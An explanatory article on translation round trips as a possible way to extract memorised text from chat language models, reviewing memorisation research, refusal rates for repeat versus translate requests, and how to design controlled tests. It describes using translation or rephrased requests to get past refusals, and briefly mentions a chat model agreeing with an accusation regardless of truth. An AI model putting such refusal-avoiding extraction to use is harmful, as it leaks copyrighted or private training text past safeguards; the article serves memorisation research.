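# Translation round trips as a way to extract memorised text from language models

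## Memorised text, extraction and what a round trip asks for

In a translation round trip, a user asks a chat model to translate an English text into another language and then back into English. Two careful human translators who each did one of these steps would seldom arrive at the original wording, since most sentences have several good translations. But a model that memorised the text during training might reproduce the original word for word, even if it declines a plain request to recite the passage. Researchers have published evidence on parts of this idea, such as whether memorised content survives a change of language, but there appears to be no paper on the complete round trip.

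### Why models memorise some text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to each token that might come next. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025), an essay on copyright and memorisation, gives the example of a model trained on fairy tales, where the most likely token after "once upon a" is probably "time". The software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Picking the most probable token at every step is called greedy decoding, and it always gives the same output for the same input.

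The probability of a whole text is the product of these single steps:

Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model assigns a higher probability to the documents in the training set. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) points out that a model could do this perfectly by memorising which token follows every opening in the data. Large models come nowhere near that on average, but they do memorise some passages. Carlini and colleagues generated 1,800 candidate passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and confirmed, with help from its developers, that more than 600 were verbatim training text. Many people had thought that such models do not leak training text because their average prediction error was only slightly lower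 on training data than on unseen text, about 10% lower for GPT-2. A small average difference does not rule out memorisation of individual passages.

Which passages a model memorises depends largely on the model's size and how often each passage is repeated in the training data. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tested the GPT-Neo family on passages from its own training set. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages that the model completed exactly by 19 percentage points. The share also rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies in the data. To check whether larger models were simply better at guessing, the team gave the same passages to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and those it completed were mostly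 number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases.

Text that many websites copy may also differ from other text in other ways, so the effect of repetition is hard to isolate in a finished model. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models from scratch and inserted chosen passages into the training data a random number of times, from zero to 256. Their 8-billion-parameter model memorised passages after fewer copies than their 1-billion-parameter model. The same number of copies had a weaker effect in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion, so memorisation depends on how frequent a passage is relative to the rest of the data. When the passages appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them. When passages were inserted equally often, the fame of the book they came from made little difference.

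Models do not always memorise a much-copied text. The developers of the open model Apertus used a training objective meant to limit verbatim recall, and *Apertus* (2025), their technical report, records no memorisation of book passages inserted into the training data, at up to 128 exposures. A round trip may therefore fail on a model because the model did not memorise the text.

### Memorisation, extraction and regurgitation

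Cooper and Grimmelmann call a piece of training data memorised when someone could reconstruct an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model, by any means. Extraction is narrower because it requires a user to deliberately and successfully prompt the model to output such a copy. Regurgitation is any output of such a copy, whether or not the user was trying to get one.

Memorisation is a property of the weights, fixed when training ends, while extraction and regurgitation happen when somebody uses the model. Any passage a model regurgitates must already be in its weights, but the weights can also contain passages that no known prompt brings out. A failed request is therefore weak evidence that a passage is absent.

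A round trip can involve either regurgitation or extraction. It is regurgitation when someone who wants to compare two versions of a famous speech receives the original wording by accident, and attempted extraction when someone chooses translation to get past a refusal. The two can occur at very different rates, and *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compares leakage in non-adversarial use with leakage when the user supplies the opening of a training document.

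Only the return leg can produce an exact copy, because even a faithful French translation of an English novel shares almost no tokens with the original. Some researchers have used wider definitions that include translations, but the narrower definition fits here because the claim about round trips concerns the exact English words.

### The 50-token test

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to measure extraction. The researcher takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50, called the prefix, and checks whether it produces the remaining 50 exactly, which is called a verbatim match. Developers run the same check on their own systems. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) used the same prefix and continuation lengths, and found much lower rates of memorisation than in the company's earlier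 models.

Fifty tokens is about 25 English words, longer than a typical sentence. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared large training collections with news articles written after those collections were complete, to find a length at which chance matches would disappear. They found no overlap longer than 25 tokens apart from direct quotations, and doubled that figure to 50 to be safe.

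Shorter matches can be misleading evidence of memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave the openings of Wikipedia passages to OLMo 2 32B, an open model with a public training set. The model reproduced ten-token continuations of passages it had never seen about 24% as often as continuations of passages in its training data. It could not have memorised the unseen passages, so it matched them because the text was predictable. Cooper and colleagues recommend also running every extraction method on comparable texts that the model cannot have seen, and claiming memorisation only where the training text scores higher than these controls can explain.

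The test can also miss memorised text when the prompt is short. In the GPT-Neo experiments of Carlini and colleagues, the largest model completed 33% of the test passages from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450. The test misses more text because it requires an exact match. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) give an example from *The Great Gatsby* in *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim*. They gave Meta's Llama 1 13B a prefix that begins "They were careless people, Tom and Daisy". Under greedy decoding, the model continued with Fitzgerald's words but ended on an ellipsis where the reference text has a full stop. The strict test therefore counts the passage as a failure, although near-verbatim scoring, which allows a small number of edits, counts it as a success.

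### What changes in a chat model

The 50-token test suits a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token. To make an aligned chat model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, developers train a base model further on instructions and human preferences until it answers questions like an assistant and declines some requests.

Nasr and colleagues named two obstacles to extraction that this extra training creates. One is the chat format. The software wraps the user's message in markers, and the model begins to write only after a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The user can no longer supply half a sentence and have the model continue from its last word. Instead, the model starts a reply, which is usually not the rest of the passage.

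The other obstacle is that the model may decline. Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT the opening of a standard description of the BBC, cut off just before the number of staff, and asked it to continue. ChatGPT apologised and said that the user had not provided complete information, although it had memorised the passage.

Together the obstacles made the model look almost free of memorised text. The team collected 50 million tokens from the chat version of GPT-3.5 by asking it to repeat random snippets and continue, and 0.02% of those tokens belonged to 50-token copies of web text. For a related model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the figure was about 0.85%. The chat version still held memorised text, since the same team later extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages from it by another method.

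Both obstacles vary between models. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial chat models with a direct request, meaning one to recite or continue a text in its original language. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the openings of well-known books, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 declined.

Text placed before a prefix can change whether a memorised passage is extractable. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that three instruction-tuned open models assigned to the true continuations of 50,000 web passages, first with the prefix alone and then with a related or an unrelated document in front of it. Strongly memorised passages stayed extractable in all three conditions. Passages near the threshold often changed status, and the added document made more of them unextractable than extractable.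 The experiment did not include translation requests, but it gives reason to expect that the wording of a request matters most for weakly memorised text.

A translation round trip is an attractive way to extract memorised text because it is an ordinary instruction. It fits the chat format, and chat models routinely translate text.

### Three forms of round trip

"Round trip" can mean different things, depending on how much of the text the user types in. The last sentence of *The Great Gatsby* is a short example that can show the difference: "So we beat on, boats against the current, borne back ceaselessly into the past."

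In the full-text form, the user pastes the whole sentence and asks the model to translate it into French and then back into English. If the result has Fitzgerald's exact words, the model may have memorised them, but it could also have copied them from the original English, which is still in the conversation.

Cooper and Grimmelmann show the problem without using translation. They asked ChatGPT to repeat the opening monologue of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* and then a parody they had written themselves, about recipes at a diner. It repeated both perfectly. Cooper and colleagues ran the comparison on the chat version of OLMo 2 32B with 3,000 training texts and 3,000 unseen ones, and the model repeated both sets exactly at the same rate. Banning requests for plain repetition would not solve this, because a user can also ask for a sentence back in lower case, as Carlini and colleagues noted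 in their 2020 paper, and the request still supplies the whole text. Translating a text there and back is a more elaborate change of the same kind, so getting a pasted text back exactly is not by itself evidence that the model memorised it.

In the partial-text form, the user supplies only part of the sentence or a changed version of it. For example, the user could supply "So we beat on, boats against the current" and ask for the complete sentence in French and then in English. If the model returns "borne back ceaselessly into the past", it has produced six words that were not in the conversation. Alternatively, the user could paste the sentence with "carried" in place of "borne" and "constantly" in place of "ceaselessly", and see whether the model restores Fitzgerald's words. Pasting a French translation into a new conversation and asking for English also counts as this form, because the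 French is a changed version of the original.

Only the missing or changed words count as evidence in this form, and some of them are weak evidence. Any competent translator would turn "le passé" into "the past". "Borne back ceaselessly" is more distinctive, though a good literary translator might still produce part of it.

In the title-only form, the user names the novel and asks for its last sentence in French and then in English. The request contains none of the wording, so an exact match must come from the weights if the chat system cannot search the web. This form gives the clearest evidence of the three, but it is also the closest to a direct request for the text, so a model that declines to recite the passage may decline this too.

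In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) proposed counting a passage as memorised only if some prompt shorter than the passage makes the model output it. They divide the number of tokens in the passage by the number in the shortest such prompt, and the result must be above one. A full-text round trip can never meet that standard because its prompt contains the passage plus an instruction, whereas a title-only request for a long passage meets it easily.

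A short prompt is still not proof of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues repeated the method on Llama 2 13B, using a computer to search for odd strings of tokens that trigger the target text. It worked for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained. Asking for a translation doesn't require such a search, but the partial-text and title-only forms need control texts for the same reason. They also need longer passages than Fitzgerald's closing line, which is well short of 50 tokens even when the model supplies all of it.

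## The proposed mechanism: why translating back could restore the exact words

A round trip can succeed where a direct request fails only if the model translates the text instead of refusing, and then, when translating back, produces the original English rather than one of the many other correct wordings. This combined explanation is an inference that nobody appears to have published. Copying, stored translations or simple repetition could produce the same output.

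### A translation request may not trigger a refusal

A model that has learned to decline requests to recite a chapter may still agree to translate one. In *Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) gave six chat models passages of 100 to 1,000 words from books, film scripts, news articles and software documentation, and asked them to repeat, extract from, paraphrase or translate the text. GPT-4 Turbo declined 53% of the requests to repeat a passage and 19% of the requests to translate one. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 22% and 4%. Mixtral 8x7B, which seldom declined anything, declined about 5% of both.

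Xu and colleagues suggest that models are less often trained to decline requests to translate or paraphrase text than requests to repeat it, but they did not test this.

Their figures also come from requests that supplied the text, so the measured gap applies to the full-text form of the round trip and not to the title-only form, in which the model must recall the passage before translating it. In an example at the start of the paper, a model refused when it would have had to answer from what it learned in training, and complied when the prompt included the passage.

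The translation back into English is more like the requests that GPT-4 Turbo usually accepted, because the foreign text is already in the conversation and the user can ask for it in English without naming the book or its author. If a model declines a title-only round trip, it will probably do so at the first step, the translation out of English.

Some models don't refuse requests to continue well-known books, as Ahmed and colleagues found with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. For these models, translating the text into another language and back would only add two steps at which the exact wording could be lost.

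### Memorisation can make one correct wording far more probable

Most foreign texts have many faithful English translations. A French version of Fitzgerald's closing sentence might be translated back as "And so we row on, boats against the stream, carried endlessly back into the past", and a reader who had seen only the French version would have no reason to object. A formula from statistical machine translation shows how memorisation could favour Fitzgerald's wording over this one.

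Let z be the foreign text and y a candidate English translation. By Bayes' rule, the probability of y given z is p(z|y) × p(y) / p(z). The term p(z) is the same for every candidate, so it can be left out when comparing them:

p(y|z) ∝ p(z|y) p(y)

The term p(z|y) measures faithfulness, meaning how likely a translator who started from the English y would be to write the foreign text z. The term p(y) is the probability of the English wording regardless of the foreign text. Engineers call this the noisy-channel model because it treats the foreign text as an English message that was garbled in transmission and has to be reconstructed. The model suits a round trip well, since the foreign text did start out as English.

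The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) notes that training on a passage raises p(y) for its exact wording. This advantage over other wordings multiplies from token to token, so it can become very large over a long passage.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives each token of a memorised 50-token wording a probability of 0.9, and each token of a 50-token paraphrase a probability of 0.4. The memorised wording then has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, and the paraphrase has a probability of 0.4⁵⁰, or about 1.3 × 10⁻²⁰. Ten billion such paraphrases have a combined probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. If they are all as faithful to the foreign text as the original is, p(z|y) is the same for every candidate and cancels. The memorised wording is then about 40 million times as probable as all ten billion paraphrases together.

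With a margin that large, the outward translation can be loose. The original would still be the more likely answer even if the foreign text fitted it a million times worse than it fitted the paraphrases.

The opening of a passage is usually harder to predict than the rest, because many texts begin in similar ways. If the first ten tokens of the memorised wording have a probability of only 0.4 each and the other forty still have 0.9 each, the wording's total probability falls to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, which is still about 12,000 times the total for the paraphrases.

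The strength of memorisation matters more. If the model gives each memorised token a probability of 0.7, the memorised wording has about 99% of the combined probability. At 0.6 per token, it has only about 6%, so a model that samples its answers would usually return a paraphrase, even though the memorised wording is still hundreds of millions of times more probable than any single paraphrase. The effect should disappear quite suddenly as memorisation weakens.

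The number of good alternatives also matters. Ten billion paraphrases of a 50-token passage amount to about 1.6 equally good options per token. With 2.25 options per token, the paraphrases together would be as probable as wording memorised with a probability of 0.9 per token. A passage that translators could phrase in many ways is therefore less likely to return exactly than one with names, figures and fixed expressions, although a good translator is also more likely to match the second kind by skill.

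### Evidence that models favour probable wording

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) applied the same formula to language models in general, with the prompt in place of the foreign text. They predicted that models would tend to produce probable text even on tasks with only one right answer. In one test, GPT-4 had to decode messages in rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. It decoded 51% correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when the answer was a jumble of words.

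The team also changed single words in ordinary sentences before encoding them. GPT-4 decoded "owl" as "own" in a question about whether some people were building "a bridge of their owl". Across all the altered sentences, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the usual version more often than the altered version, which was the correct answer.

GPT-4 was much worse at decoding rot-10, a rarer cipher, and some of its answers were famous quotations unrelated to the message. It decoded a sentence about a university professor as the beginning of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. McCoy and colleagues explain these errors with the formula, which implies that the less a model has learned about how the input relates to the answer, the more its answer depends on how probable a text is regardless of the input. A round trip through a language the model handles badly could fail in the same way, returning a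 well-known passage other than the one the user started with.

The effect also appears in OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found that o1's accuracy on a cipher task ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

Memorised phrases can even override an explicit instruction. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a task called Memo Trap, in which a model has to finish the saying "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of "fonder". In most model families, larger models did worse, and GPT-4 scored below chance. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested later reasoning models and found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini improved at the task as they reasoned for longer, while Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it.

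In Memo Trap, reciting the saying breaks the instruction, whereas Fitzgerald's original sentence is a correct translation of a French version of it. Models that follow instructions more closely may therefore avoid the error in Memo Trap and still return memorised English on a round trip.

### Where the formula is only an analogy

A chat model uses a single network to assign a probability to the next token given everything in the conversation, including the instruction, the foreign text and the English written so far. It does not calculate p(z|y) and p(y) separately and multiply them. McCoy and colleagues expect models to behave roughly as the formula describes, but do not claim that models carry out the calculation. They also leave aside the extra training that turns a base model into a chat model. That training can change the probability of a memorised wording, so a probability measured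 on the base model may not hold for the chat model.

Another difference is that the formula compares complete texts, while a model picks one token at a time. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) explains that finding the most probable complete text can still be hard even when the probability of each next token can be calculated efficiently. Much may therefore depend on the first few words of the return leg. A model that begins with "And so we row on" has already left Fitzgerald's wording, even if his full sentence was the most probable translation overall. If it begins with "So we beat on, boats against the current", those words act like the prefix in a 50-token test, and the model may produce the rest from memory with little help from the French.

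A model can also deviate briefly from the original wording and then return to it, producing a near-verbatim match. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that models can sometimes reproduce works almost exactly even when nobody can extract them verbatim.

Finally, the analogy assumes that the foreign text leads the model to the memorised passage. The 50-token test uses the original English as the cue, whereas the translation preserves only the meaning, the order of ideas and perhaps some names.

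There is some evidence that cues of this kind can work. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training Pythia, a family of open models, on data with inserted passages and found that internal states encoding high-level features of the text trigger the memorised sequences. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) showed that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 could produce verbatim book text from plot summaries, but only after further training on that task. A round trip involves no such training.

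In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing a text's language separately from the effect of changing its wording. They took English web text that led up to an email address, phone number or Twitter handle, and checked whether open models would produce the contact detail. The models sometimes produced it when the text was closely translated into Italian, Spanish, French or German. They succeeded much less often when the original wording was lost, even if the text stayed in English.

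This suggests that a literal outward translation gives a better cue than a free one. But a phone number is the same in every language, so the models did not have to choose between English wordings, which is the harder part of a round trip.

### Other explanations for an exact return

The simplest alternative is that the model copied the English from earlier in the conversation. Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023) had to rule out copying in *MADLAD-400*, where they tested a dedicated translation model for memorisation. In some tests they asked it to "translate" a text into the language it was already in, so they gave it 50 tokens and counted only output that continued the training text for another 50. The model did this in 113 of the 370 languages tested. When it had to translate between two different languages, they found memorised text for only 16 of 146, which they suggest is because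 the task is harder. The model was small and specialised, so these results are weak evidence of how often a chat model would do the same.

A researcher can also prevent copying by starting a new conversation for the translation back. *Information Loss in LLMs' Multilingual Translation* (2025) used this design to study translation quality. GPT-4 translated 1,000 English sentences into 88 languages and back, handling each sentence separately and without conversation history. The same procedure would suit a test for memorised text, which the study did not look for.

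Alternatively, the model may have learned a published translation together with the original. Many famous books exist in both French and English, and a model trained on both versions could have learned to link a particular French sentence to its English counterpart, so it would not need to choose among faithful wordings.

*Finding Memo* (Raunak and Menezes, 2022) found stored pairs of this kind in an English–German translation model trained on 48 million sentence pairs. It counted a pair as memorised if the model produced the exact German from no more than three quarters of the English, and 520 of about 208,000 pairs met this criterion. In one pair, the English was "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses", and the German translation in the training data left out the mention of courses. The model still gave the shortened German when the researchers changed "Spanish" to "University" or "Summer".

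If a model recovered the exact words from a stored pair of passage and published translation, the result would still be memorised text, because the English comes from the model's weights. But it would depend on the outward translation being close to the published one. To check for this in their own experiment, Nazare and colleagues searched the web, including archived pages, for 200 of their translated passages of each type. They concluded that the translations were not available online. Other researchers could run the same check on the foreign text from a round trip.

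Neither route shows which document the model learned the words from. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can complete a passage exactly even when a standard search for overlapping text finds no copy in its training data.

Repeated sampling could also make translation look more effective than it is. Chat models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same request can give different answers. If an exact wording has a 0.5% chance of appearing in each attempt, it has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 200 attempts. A user who tries one direct request and then many round trips might credit the translation for a result that came from the extra attempts.

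Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a claim about extraction should state how often a given kind of input produces the memorised output. In experiments with open models, Nasr and colleagues found that distinct memorised text kept growing almost in proportion to total output, even after several hundred billion tokens. A fair comparison gives both methods the same number of attempts and counts the failures.

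Repeating the round trip does not remove the uncertainty. *Cyclic linguistic attractors?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, describes using Google Translate to translate two sentences from a CNN news story into French and back repeatedly. The wording seemed to settle after a couple of cycles, so a stable result can come from translation alone.

Three comparisons can help separate these explanations. The table gives the expected results if each explanation were the only cause of the exact matches.

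| Explanation | Return leg in a new conversation | Language with no published translation of the text | Same number of direct requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation favours the original wording | Matches continue | Matches continue if the translation is accurate | Fewer matches if the model often declines |
| Copying from the conversation | Matches fall to the rate for control texts | Matches continue | Fewer matches, since the text is not supplied |
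| Stored pair of original and translation | Matches continue | Matches largely disappear | Fewer matches if the model often declines |
| Repeated sampling | Matches continue at the same rate | Matches continue at a similar rate | About as many matches |

Because a base model does not decline direct requests, testing one can show whether a round trip does anything besides avoid refusals. If the model completes a passage from its English prefix but returns a paraphrase when it translates a foreign version, it has memorised the passage but the translation does not extract it. If it returns the exact English from a newly made translation more often than it does for comparable control texts, memorisation is affecting its choice of words.

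## Translation requests tried on chat models, and how to tell memory from skilled translation

Nobody appears to have published a case of a chat model declining a direct request for an English text and then reproducing it word for word after a round trip, so the effect is still a hypothesis. The published evidence covers parts of it: round trips that start from other languages, one-way translations that contain lines from a known English version, and counts of how often models agree to translate copyrighted text.

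### Published round trips

The best-known legal evidence of memorised text came from the ordinary prefix method, not translation. When The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, it filed a 127-page exhibit of articles that GPT-4 had reproduced in large part. The Stanford AI Lab explains in a blog post on memorisation that GPT-4 produced this text after receiving the articles' opening sentences.

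In the closest published result, *Paradox of poetic intent in back-translation*, Weigang and Brom (2025) translated Chinese texts, including scientific abstracts and literary metaphors, into an intermediate language and back to see how much of their meaning and cultural nuance survived. They used five language models and three traditional translation systems. The preprint used English as the intermediate language and included GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek V3. Some models returned the original Chinese word for word, which Weigang and Brom attribute to memory.

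Copying or skill could also explain this. The procedure is a full-text round trip that starts from the complete Chinese text, and scientific abstracts contain many terms with only one accepted translation. Similarity scores between the returned text and the original are the same however the model produced it. Repeating the procedure on Chinese texts written after the models' training would show how much was memory. The preprint also links word-for-word returns to "quasi-self-awareness", a claim that an exact match cannot support.

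People usually run translation round trips to change a text's wording. *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025) describes the technique as a type of paraphrasing, which researchers use to produce extra examples with the same meaning and different words. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) gives examples of short English texts that NLLB, an open translation model, translated into Chinese and back. A picture that "runs a mere 84 minutes" became a film that "is only 84 minutes long", and "tenaska", the name of an energy company, came back as "Fish".

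Translation systems also tend to favour common words, as *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* notes. An author's unusual word is therefore more likely than a common one to disappear on a round trip, so it is better evidence of memory if it returns.

At least one study has tried to prevent recitation. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to check 3,000 English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. The model translated each one back into Pali for comparison with the source, and was told not to reconstruct source text that it had not seen. A model that recited the scripture from memory would hide any errors in the English. The instruction does not show how often GPT-5.5 would have recited the text without it.

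### Known English wording in one-way translations

Asking a model to translate a foreign classic into English can partly test the return leg of a round trip, because the model may reproduce the wording of a published English translation if one was in its training data.

The blogger auerstack reported a small case of this in *AI Translates Pushkin*. ChatGPT produced an English verse translation of Pushkin, and auerstack recognised the first two lines from James Falen's published translation. Two lines of rhymed verse are hard to match by accident, because the translator has to fit metre and rhyme as well as meaning. But they are much shorter than 50 tokens, and auerstack picked them out because they matched. ChatGPT agreed that the lines were similar when challenged, but this adds little because a chat model may agree with an accusation whether or not it is true, and it has no record of where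 its words came from.

*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) looked for the same effect more systematically, in translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen. One of the test texts had two published English translations. On measures of shared wording, the models' versions were closer to Johnston's translation in 67–73% of comparisons. COMET, a measure of translation quality that depends less on exact wording, favoured Singer and van der Eijk's in 77%.

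The models' versions scored between 0.13 and 0.36 against the published translations on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers would expect verbatim reproduction to score above 0.5. They concluded that memorisation probably played some role but that the evidence was inconclusive. A low score for a whole passage doesn't rule out a short exact copy within it, so a test for memorised text should also report the longest exact run.

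Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025), in *OWL*, came closer to testing the return leg of an English round trip. They used Microsoft Translator to translate passages from 20 English novels into six languages, including Sesotho and Tahitian, for which they could find no published translation of the books. GPT-4o named the book and author for 69.4% of these passages. When the researchers hid a character's name, it supplied the right one for 6.3%. Accuracy was close to zero on books published in 2024, which they used to estimate chance performance.

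GPT-4o could therefore often recognise an English book from a translation it had not seen in training. The gap between the two figures suggests that recognising a book is much easier than reproducing its sentences. The team also asked models to continue passages, but did not score continuations from the new translations because the correct continuation was unclear. Translating back into English avoids that difficulty, since the output can be compared with the English original.

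### Requests to translate copyrighted text

The study by Xu and colleagues is the main evidence on whether chat models comply with requests for the first translation in a round trip. They built 43,200 requests from 40 texts. Each text appeared at three lengths, and each length appeared with the original copyright notice, a plain "All Rights Reserved", or no notice. They combined each version with 30 wordings of each of the four tasks.

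GPT-4 Turbo showed the widest gap between how often it declined to repeat text and how often it declined to translate it. The two Llama 3 models also declined to repeat text more often than to translate it, and the smaller one declined 11% of repetition requests and 1% of translation requests. The other three models declined less than 5% of either kind, so there were almost no refusals to avoid by asking for a translation.

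GPT-4 Turbo refused requests to translate a text more often than requests to paraphrase it or extract part of it, such as the first sentence. It declined none of the paraphrase requests and fewer than 5% of the extraction requests. Asking for one sentence at a time could therefore avoid refusals more often than asking for a translation, at least when the user has already supplied the text.

The phrasing of the task changed how all six models responded, and GPT-4 Turbo was the most sensitive to it. GPT-4 Turbo was also the only model whose output changed much with the copyright notice. A single refused request is therefore a poor baseline, because another phrasing might have worked.

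Xu and colleagues used GPT-4 to decide whether each answer was a refusal, and human reviewers agreed with 98% of the 200 judgements they checked. But a refusal can still contain the memorised text. In one case, a model refused to repeat copyrighted text and offered an original story instead, but its output still overlapped heavily with the passage. Another model refused in French to translate a passage into French, so a program that counted any French answer as a translation would have been wrong. A round-trip test therefore has to compare the returned words with the original.

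The study did not ask for the text back in English. It scored translations by how closely their meaning matched the source, so a model could score well without having memorised the text. About half the books and all the news articles dated from 2024, so some of the texts were probably new to the models. The models were all released by 2024, and developers change refusal training between releases, so current models may behave differently.

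The language of a request can also affect the answer. Researchers who tested popular song lyrics in English, Chinese, French and Korean found that many widely used models protected copyright unevenly across languages. They measured how much of the lyrics the models reproduced, how often they declined, and how often they made lyrics up. The last measure matters because a model that declines less often in one language may just be inventing more lyrics.

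Comparing a round trip requested in French with a direct request in English would therefore vary both the language of the request and the use of translation. If the round trip returned more text, the cause might be weaker refusal training in French rather than translation.

### How often skill alone would return the exact words

Suppose that a skilled translator, working from a French version of an English text, chooses the original English token 80% of the time, and that each choice is independent of the others. The probability of matching 50 tokens in a row is then

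0.8⁵⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵

or about one in 70,000. The 80% figure is only an illustration, but it shows why length matters so much. The table gives the chance of an exact match for other rates and lengths.

| Chance of choosing the original token | 10 tokens in a row | 25 tokens in a row | 50 tokens in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.4% | 0.0014% |
| 90% | 35% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 28% | 8% |
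| 98% | 82% | 60% | 36% |

If a skilled translator has an 80% chance of matching each token of the original, a ten-token match is unremarkable, but a 50-token match in a passage chosen beforehand is strong evidence against skill alone. If the chance is 98%, even a 50-token match is weak evidence. Rates that high are plausible for lists of names, legal formulas and technical definitions, where a translator has few choices.

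An average match rate can therefore be misleading. Suppose a translator matches 80% of tokens in most passages but 98% in one predictable passage in a hundred. The predictable passages raise the overall chance of a 50-token match to about 0.4%, roughly 250 times the chance for an ordinary passage. A researcher who used the average would mistake many of these matches for memory.

Searching a long text for its best match creates a similar problem. A novel of 100,000 tokens contains almost 100,000 overlapping stretches of 50 tokens. If the translator matches 80% of tokens, the chance of at least one exact 50-token run somewhere in the book is about 25%. Finding one such run in a novel is therefore weak evidence of memorisation, but it would be strong evidence if the researcher had chosen that passage in advance.

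False matches also became rarer with length in an ordinary extraction test, nearly disappearing when Cooper and colleagues lengthened the continuations in their Wikipedia test from ten tokens to 50. At 50 tokens, OLMo 2 32B matched 0.74% of the training passages and only one of the 5,000 later ones, and that passage contained text from the training data.

A round trip should produce more chance matches than the Wikipedia test did, because the model gets the meaning of the passage from the foreign text. In the Wikipedia test, the model had to guess both what the passage would mention next and how it would be worded. A 50-token match is therefore weaker evidence of memorisation on a round trip than in the standard test.

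### Exact matches that are not memory

A long exact match can mislead even when the text was in the training data. In an example from the Stanford AI Lab, researchers gave Pythia 6.9B the beginning of a list of medical abbreviations, such as "AST" for aspartate aminotransferase, and the model completed the list exactly as it appeared in its training data. The sequence occurred there only once, so Pythia appeared to have memorised it from a single exposure.

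The researchers then tested a copy of Pythia saved earlier in training, before it had reached that sequence, and it produced the same words. It could not have memorised them from a text it had not yet seen, so the match only looked like memorisation. The full names of the abbreviations are standard medical terms, and the prompt had already set the pattern of the list.

The same list would probably come through a round trip unchanged too. Any competent medical translator could turn a French version into the same English terms, in the same order and with the same abbreviations. If a researcher then found the list in the training data, the exact match would not be evidence that the model had memorised it.

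According to the Stanford AI Lab, measuring memorisation means asking what would have happened if the model had never seen the text. Its researchers tested this directly by training two copies of a model from the same starting point, adding a chosen passage to the data for only one of them. Outsiders cannot do this with a commercial chat model, and they seldom have access to earlier versions from the same training run, so they have to compare different texts instead of different models.

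A model can also use both memory and skill within a sentence. Most models with about seven billion parameters have memorised the opening of the first Harry Potter book, in which the Dursleys are "proud to say that they were perfectly normal, thank you very much". The Stanford AI Lab found that the word "thank" depended on features of the name "Dursley" in the prompt, while "much" depended only on the words "thank" and "very" before it. Anyone who knows English could supply "much" there, so an exact match can be longer than the part the model had to remember.

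The model gave the same continuation when the researchers changed the house number or replaced the Dursleys with "Mr and Mrs Slytherin". This is some evidence that translating a passage back into its original language could also trigger memorised text, since a translation also keeps some features of the original and changes others. But all the altered prompts were in English and stayed close to the original sentence.

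Researchers disagree about how much an exact match proves in general. Liu and colleagues deleted passages from a training set, along with other text that shared word sequences with them, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed many of the deleted passages exactly. Cooper and colleagues object that near-duplicates remained in the data, so the model had in effect seen those passages. But they too accept a match as evidence of memory only after a comparison with unseen text, so on either view, finding the passage in the training data is not enough to show that the model memorised it.

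### Designing a test

A fair comparison between translation requests and direct requests needs the same model version, the same language, the same number of attempts and an equal variety of wordings.

A few failed direct requests do not show that direct requests never work. A request that works 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing 20 times in a row, so after 20 failures the researcher can only say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 14%. After 300 failures, that upper limit falls to about 1%.

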